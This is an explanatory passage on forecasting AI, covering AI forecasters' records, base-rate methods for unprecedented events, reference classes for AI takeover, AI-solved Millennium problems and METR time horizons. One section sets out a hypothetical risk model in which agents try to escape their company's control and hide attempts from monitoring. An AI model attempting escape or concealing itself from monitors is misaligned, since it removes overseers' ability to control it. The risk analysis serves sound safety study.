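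Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less data to extrapolate. More measurement would help with quantities such as revenue or working hours, but it may help less with politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with what happened. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo adds that politics and culture increasingly determine how AI will turn out, so a good record of predicting capabilities is becoming less useful.

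The risk of a catastrophe also depends on how people use AI and respond to it, and almost none of the settled questions tested forecasts of that.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and the best are about as good as skilled people on ordinary questions. Earlier claims that AI had reached this level often relied on tests using questions whose answers were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such tests because information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads. Organisers avoid the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

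Metaculus compares human and AI forecasters by having ten of its best humans and the ten best bots answer the same questions. It uses a logarithmic score, where zero means the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving about 18% less probability than the humans to what happened. For spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 on 99 shared questions. The humans did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

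*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, well within the range of chance. Four of the ten people still beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered the result.

ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and require more judgment than extending a data series. However, the human scores date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust them statistically to compare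 them with answers to newer questions.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. De Neufville has been working with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament results support the change of mind.

Cheap forecasts of this quality would help most if they extended to the questions that policymakers ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes several doubts about whether they do. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a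 saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real election.

Alexander also calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", because the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year, including on famous mathematics problems. Some experts think nothing unusual needs explaining, and the small number of independent cases gives them some support. If the anomaly is real, asking an AI system instead of a superforecaster will not remove the error, because both make it.

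### Forecasting scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict discoveries. It turned 4,760 scientific results, published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines, into more than 17,000 questions. The questions asked whether a result would appear by a certain date, which of four methods would produce it, or when it would appear.

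GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six models, picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 49% of the time about whether a result would appear, and no model did better than 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late. For example, it expected one finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025.

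These results are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on results from before its training cutoff, some of which it may have read about. The yes-or-no questions may therefore test knowledge of very narrow details as much as foresight. Many of the "no" cases were created by altering the description of a real finding, and the altered version can be hard to tell from the original.

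The late dates are partly a statistical effect. Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for results that had already appeared. Suppose a finding is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years. A well-informed forecaster will predict that it arrives in two years. If researchers then test only findings that arrived in the first year, those findings will have taken six months on average, and the forecaster will seem a year and a half too late. This selection could explain much of the models' apparent pessimism, though Wu and colleagues did not measure how much.

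The models also lacked the specialised forecasting software that the leading systems on ForecastBench use. Letting them search older publications improved their answers but left a substantial gap. A fairer test would give the best forecasting systems a list of possible discoveries in advance, including many that may never happen, and score every forecast when its deadline arrives.

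## Base rates for events that have never happened

No AI system has wiped out humanity, and until 2026 none had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Dividing past events by past opportunities gives a base rate of zero in such cases, which would mean that nothing can ever happen for the first time. Statisticians have two standard ways to get a more sensible estimate for events that have never happened.

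### Laplace's rule and the rule of three

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown probability p of producing the event, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, each value of p deserves a weight proportional to p^s(1 − p)^(n−s). The probability of the event on the next trial is the weighted average of p, or

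∫p^(s+1)(1 − p)^(n−s) dp / ∫p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Since ∫p^a(1 − p)^b dp = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, nearly everything cancels, leaving

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. After 100 trials and no events, the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. The chance of at least one event in the next m trials, after none in n, is

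m/(n + m + 1)

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess, and it needs no assumption about which values of p are likely. It finds the value of p at which an empty record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without an event, the upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3%. The same calculation, applied to the earlier example of 30,000 safe answers, puts the model's failure rate below about one in 10,000.

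Neither rule is very reassuring about a long future. After n trials without an event, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 − e^(−3m/n) on the chance that it happens in the next m trials. If the future holds as many trials as the past, that limit is 95%. Getting it below 1% takes a record about 300 times as long as the period ahead. Humans have survived natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes for at least 200,000 years, so the method puts the chance that one of these wipes them out in the next century below about 0.15%. That limit may be too low, because humans could only ever observe a record in which they had survived.

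Advanced AI has existed for only a few years. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, because only the ratio of past to future trials matters, and there would be many billions of both.

### What counts as a trial

Tom Davidson applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so under Laplace's rule this person should put the chance of AGI in the following 16 years, by 2036, at 16/81, or about 20%.

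Davidson finds this far too high, because Laplace's rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years a 91% chance. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

The length of a trial matters much less once the record is long. With monthly trials, the probability by 2036 is 192/961, still 20%. The starting date matters far more. Counting from 1800, with the industrial revolution, gives 7%, and counting from 2000, when computers as powerful as the brain became affordable on some estimates, gives 43%. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar time gives 71%, because the field is growing so fast that the 16 years to 2036 contain a large share of all the work done by then.

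Davidson's "semi-informative priors" replace the 50% with a lower chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, and the forecaster keeps Laplace's weight on one imaginary success, then after n failures the chance of success within m more trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. To choose N, Davidson looks at several reference classes, including 11 ambitious scientific and technical goals that took a median of 75 years to reach. These suggest values between 100 and 1,000, and the central choice of 300 gives 4% by 2036. The other estimates are:

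| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A percentage increase in total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Combining these with weights chosen by intuition, Davidson arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The 64 failed years have very little effect on this answer. If N is 300, they lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must therefore have grounds other than its failure to arrive so far. But the same calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on N, which Davidson chose by judgment from loosely similar cases.

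A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, calls the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI was. Davidson replies, in effect, that the trials need not be real because they are only a way to spread probability over the amount of work AGI might take. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the choice of N remains just as subjective.

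The method also leaves out how close AI already is to the goal, as Davidson acknowledges. That was reasonable for a starting point, but by 2026 someone coming out of isolation would learn more from using a current model for an afternoon than from the count of years.

### Which past cases resemble an AI takeover

For extinction, forecasters have no record of AI attempts at all and must borrow one. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of possible reference classes and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI wipes out humanity by 2070. Depending on how one selects and combines them, the answer is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are the main groups, with figures for a fifty-year period:

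| Reference class | Highest value | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more capable one appears | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Human extinction through earlier threatening inventions | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Human extinction through an existing AI system | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Human extinction through other alleged threats, such as asteroids | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

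Much of the spread comes from the averaging method. A geometric average multiplies n values and takes the nth root, so a few tiny values pull it down a long way. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.3%. The choice of average, which has nothing to do with AI, can therefore change the result more than tenfold.

For the inventions, the estimate varies by about a factor of ten depending on what counts as a trial. None of them has caused extinction, and Freitas-Groff starts from a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. The lowest estimate for this class, 0.61%, comes from counting 81 separate inventions, and the highest, 6.3%, from counting about seven categories of invention.

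Freitas-Groff calls the work rough. At least one entry must be wrong, because the geometric average for existing AI systems is higher than the highest value in that class.

The comparison with other species gives the highest estimates of risk, and people who warn about AI often use it. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached their continents. But people design and test AI systems and decide when to deploy them, and those animals had no such control over humans. The comparison with asteroids gives the lowest estimates, but it omits the main worry about AI, which is that a capable system might pursue its goals even when people resist.

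Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing classes that support its view. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That is useful, but it does little to settle the disagreement, because the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 includes the medians of both the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor would also say that none of the classes is relevant to whether people can control a superintelligent AI.

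### One solved problem in 25 years

A forecast about mathematics allows a fuller test, because the outcome is now known. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. In August and September 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another.

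Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of (1 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 7.4%, after one success in 25 years. A forecaster could instead count problem-years. Seven problems were open for three years and six for another 22, or about 153 problem-years in total. The rule then gives each open problem a 2/155, or 1.3%, chance of being solved in the next year. With six still open, the chance that at least one is solved is again 7.4%.

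The starting date matters here too. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's research, objects that the problems are much older than the prize. He puts their average age at roughly 100 years, which gives about 700 problem-years and a combined rate of only 1.7% a year for all six.

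After one event in n trials, the chance of at least one more in the next m is

1 − n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1))

which gives the first two rows below.

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 | 30% | 60% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from when the problems arose | 8% | 21% |
| Median expert on the panel | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 40% | 80% |

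The experts' 60% matches the first row, but probably by coincidence. The base rates cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates. They pointed instead to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Experts with low forecasts stressed that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. Murphy and colleagues report that for 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

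AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, much closer to the panel's view, though only 17 people had answered.

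### What broke the base rate

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In October, OpenAI's AI proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, from the mathematics of particle physics. The other half, on the "mass gap", remains open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

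According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Metaculus forecasters were predicting days before that proof that the hypothesis would be solved in 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that some of the Metaculus forecasts were probably out of date, so a current median would have been somewhat earlier but still far from 2026.

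Bad luck probably doesn't explain these misses. If solutions came independently at 7.4% a year, two or more would arrive in the same year only about once every 400 years. Laplace's rule assumes every trial has the same chance of success, but a year of mathematics in 2026 was not the same kind of trial as a year in 2010.

One change was the amount of work. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, and they finished 88 hours after the first agents started. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. A forecaster counting hours of effort, as Davidson did with researchers, would have expected the pace to rise. But effort alone can't explain the result, because 10,000 copies of a much weaker model would probably have failed.

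The solutions were also linked, because each success made the next more likely. OpenAI tried its new model on all the open problems after hearing a rumour that two had been solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI. When OpenAI's agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI had announced in October.

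Much of this uncertainty was about something measurable. By early September OpenAI had a model that could solve Navier–Stokes, or was within days of having one, since training continued during the attempt. The company found out by trying. Willison estimates that the whole effort, including the other problems, would have cost about $15 million at the public prices of an existing OpenAI model. Outsiders could not run that test, but they had some evidence. Hassabis named the wrong company but was only about two months off on the date. Mayland, who gave Hassabis's statement more weight than anything else, gave a much higher forecast for 2030 than the panel.

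Public test scores were of limited help. Todd knew them well and still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that AI would find new ideas much harder than difficult questions with known answers. Nobody had measured that difference in difficulty either.

After the Riemann proof, a prediction market's price implied a chance of over 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, before 2028. A week earlier, it had implied 5%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction. Traders had good reason to abandon the old base rate, but two full solutions in eleven weeks don't establish a reliable new one, since the remaining problems may be harder.

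### How a waiting rule rewards the wrong forecast

Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. He read the question as counting a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution be published in a suitable journal or other outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it before the institute will consider it. Recognition by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025.

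The institute has described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, but it has not awarded a prize. Mayland's 2% forecast will almost certainly earn a Brier score of 0.0004, which is close to perfect. It would have scored 0.96 if the question had been whether the mathematics would be done by 2027. Todd calls the 7% forecast "woefully off", but it would score about 0.005 if judged by whether the institute awards a prize.

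Mayland had read the rules, and his 40% for 2030 shows that he expected rapid progress. Someone who thought AI could never do serious mathematics might also have said 2% for 2027 and received the same score. Forecasters' records on such questions show how carefully they read the rules, which is a real forecasting skill, but not how well they understand AI.

The question for 2030 has the same flaw. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture after the proof appeared, and a similar delay would push the Navier–Stokes prize past the deadline. An expert who foresaw the proof and said 90% could then score worse than one who didn't and said 10%. Organisers could avoid this by asking separately when a proof will appear and when the institute will recognise it.

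Traders face the same difficulty. Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* doesn't count disproofs unless its rules specifically include them. OpenAI's agents showed that fluid flow can break down, so the market might not count their solution even if the Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize for it.

### Estimating a disaster from its parts

When an event has no useful record, engineers and scientists sometimes break it into steps that have one, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. This method has worked very well for asteroids and less well for machines that people operate.

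No large asteroid has struck Earth in recorded history, but astronomers can count the asteroids whose orbits come near it, calculate how often objects on such orbits collide with it, and check the result against craters. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the average chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits Earth at about 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and know that none of them will hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% could, so the chance for this century falls to about 1 in 120,000. For most of these asteroids, astronomers no longer need a base rate because they know the orbits. The effects of an impact are the least certain part, because nobody has observed how much dust one would raise or how many people would starve.

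In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core. By multiplying the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, it estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of operating a single reactor. Reviewers in 1978 could not determine whether this estimate was too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

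The next year, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by then. But the study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident. By 2011, after roughly 14,000 reactor-years worldwide, there had been two more accidents with core meltdowns, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the study's rate, the expected total was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 3%.

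That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Fukushima is stronger evidence against the method. One tsunami knocked out the power supply and its backups together, and three cores melted. Two safety systems that each fail once in a thousand demands should both fail once in a million only if nothing can disable them at the same time.

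Before any Space Shuttle had been lost, NASA managers put the chance of losing one at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman found this disagreement after Challenger broke apart in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The engineers' figure gives a 22% chance of a loss within 25 flights and the managers' gives 0.025%, so the disaster supported the engineers' figure over the managers' by about 900 to 1. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

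People could have rejected the managers' confidence before the accident. By the rule of three, 24 successful flights show only that the risk was below about 12%, but there was other evidence. Feynman compared the shuttle with other rockets, which had failed about once in 25 launches, and allowed for better technology and care. He also looked at the parts, including the booster joint whose failure destroyed Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the joints' rubber seals on earlier flights, in one case burning a third of the way through, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the seals were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood the joint.

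### What AI risk would need for the same treatment

An estimate of this kind for AI would start with a specific route to disaster. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year, that an agent tries to escape the company's control in one task in a million, that monitoring misses one attempt in a hundred, and that one escape in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. These invented figures give 1,000 attempts and ten escapes a year, and an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.1%.

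The company can count its tasks. It could estimate the rate of attempts by examining a large random sample of its agents' work, if its reviewers can recognise an attempt. It could test the monitoring with staged attempts, but these may be easier to catch than real ones, and the steps may share a cause, as at Fukushima. If the agents most inclined to escape are also the best at hiding it, monitoring might miss half of the attempts instead of 1%, which would mean 500 escapes a year and a risk of about 5%.

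The company would also have to repeat the measurements for each new model, whereas a valve's failure rate stays roughly the same for years. And it would need similar estimates for every other important route, including deliberate misuse, because leaving a route out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

The last step is the hardest to measure. If 20 escapes had all ended harmlessly, the rule of three could only show that the share of escapes leading to catastrophe is below about 15%, a limit 1,500 times the figure in the example. Data on smaller incidents would help if researchers knew how the frequency of small incidents relates to that of large ones, as seismologists do for earthquakes. Until they know this, the estimate of the total risk remains partly a guess. The company could still use the measured steps to compare precautions, since halving the number of escapes would halve the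 risk from this route whatever share of them lead to catastrophe.

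## Measuring what AI can do and how fast it speeds up research

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the length of the tasks models can complete and how much models speed up AI research. Researchers can measure both because the systems already exist. But METR has been running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and AI companies hold most of the data on their own research.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

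METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has four steps:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts the task as four hours long. If it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.
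2. A model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people a time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR chooses h and β for each model to match its results as closely as possible.
4. METR reads the horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

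Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is an S-shaped logistic curve, and β sets its steepness. Values of h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With these values, the model's 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, so someone who needs it to succeed four times in five can rely on it only for tasks up to about a tenth of h.

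The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and AI agents usually finish their successful attempts several times faster. It is also an average over very different tasks. In one METR analysis, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

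METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software. The people it times are new to the project, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks.

### What the trend settles

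If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, it reaches a target T after

D × log₂(T/H)

months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about three hours on the version of METR's chart described by Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is log₂(167/3) = 5.8 doublings away. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a month 41 months after GPT-5, in January 2029. At the four-month pace of more recent models, it would take 23 months and arrive in July 2027.

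Errors in the starting figure matter less than the choice of pace, which shifts the date by 17 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower.

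The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. If its time estimates for the other 26 are too high, recent models look more capable than they are and progress looks faster than it is.

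Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, some of the progress from GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes to OpenAI o1's 40 minutes was easier than it looked. The finding is less of a problem for extrapolating from a horizon of several hours, as long as difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond the longest tasks tested.

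The doubling time may also keep shrinking. METR sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Nobody has much data on when that would happen or how sharply growth would speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only this assumption moves the forecast arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

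### How the tests ran out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if its tasks include some the model can do and some it can't. Its suite in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the faster pace of about four months per doubling.

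Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Among other reasonable choices, METR tested leaving out the publicly available tasks. This cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those problems.

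In one of these tests, METR changed the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. The altered tasks are much shorter than those near the horizon, so the drop reflects a flaw in the method rather than the model's ability.

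In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR said only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with the tasks it had.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. METR also needs tasks that a computer can grade, but AI companies train their models on that kind of work, so the scores tend to overstate how well the models do elsewhere. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, but METR had no tasks in which the model works with a person, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

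Measuring high reliability would be harder still. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since it takes about 300 successes without a failure to put the failure rate below 1%. Timing one person on each of 300 tasks of 160 hours would take 24 person-years of full-time work and cost $2.4 million. Almost every task would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

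### The best models in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That length has risen from three hours to 40 in the 15 months since GPT-5, which implies a doubling about every four months, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

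A month of work is only 2.1 doublings away from 40 hours. Those doublings take about eight months if the doubling time is four months, and 14 months if it is seven. The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk from 17 months to six.

The models did worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. People were also better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on well-specified programming and still do badly at a shorter job that depends on judgment.

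### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

AI companies can study agents on the work their researchers actually do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents complete research tasks unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
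|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a rough horizon. If tasks in the two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, near the middle of each band, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubled every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but the October horizon was only about a twentieth of the week reported in METR's update. Each month has only two figures, too few to check the fit.

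Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. In the fit above, the 80% horizon also grows slowly, from 13 minutes to 16, though both values are far below the table's shortest band.

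Some of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task estimated at two hours might take METR's newcomers a day. The rest is probably because real work is much messier than test tasks. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

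OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rates understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and they overstate what agents could do across the whole job if researchers keep the hardest tasks for themselves.

Success rates alone are also not enough to calculate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a researcher gives an agent tasks that would each take the researcher three hours. The agent completes 46% of them, and the researcher does the rest. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour per task, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as before. If instructing and checking takes an hour, the speed-up falls to 1.15. METR thinks that measuring this time properly would require screen recordings or detailed logs from the tools people use.

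In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still chose research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

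### How much faster AI research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the range was 1.3 to three times and that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

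If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the speed-up of labour is the square of the speed-up of software.

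Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times, which, when squared, implies that AI has made researchers four to nine times as productive. Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's estimate is about ten times by now, with wide uncertainty. Squaring widens the range of estimates. If software produced half of the earlier progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to three times implies that software progress is 1.6 to five times as fast and researchers are 2.6 to 25 times as productive.

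Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate but adds little support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

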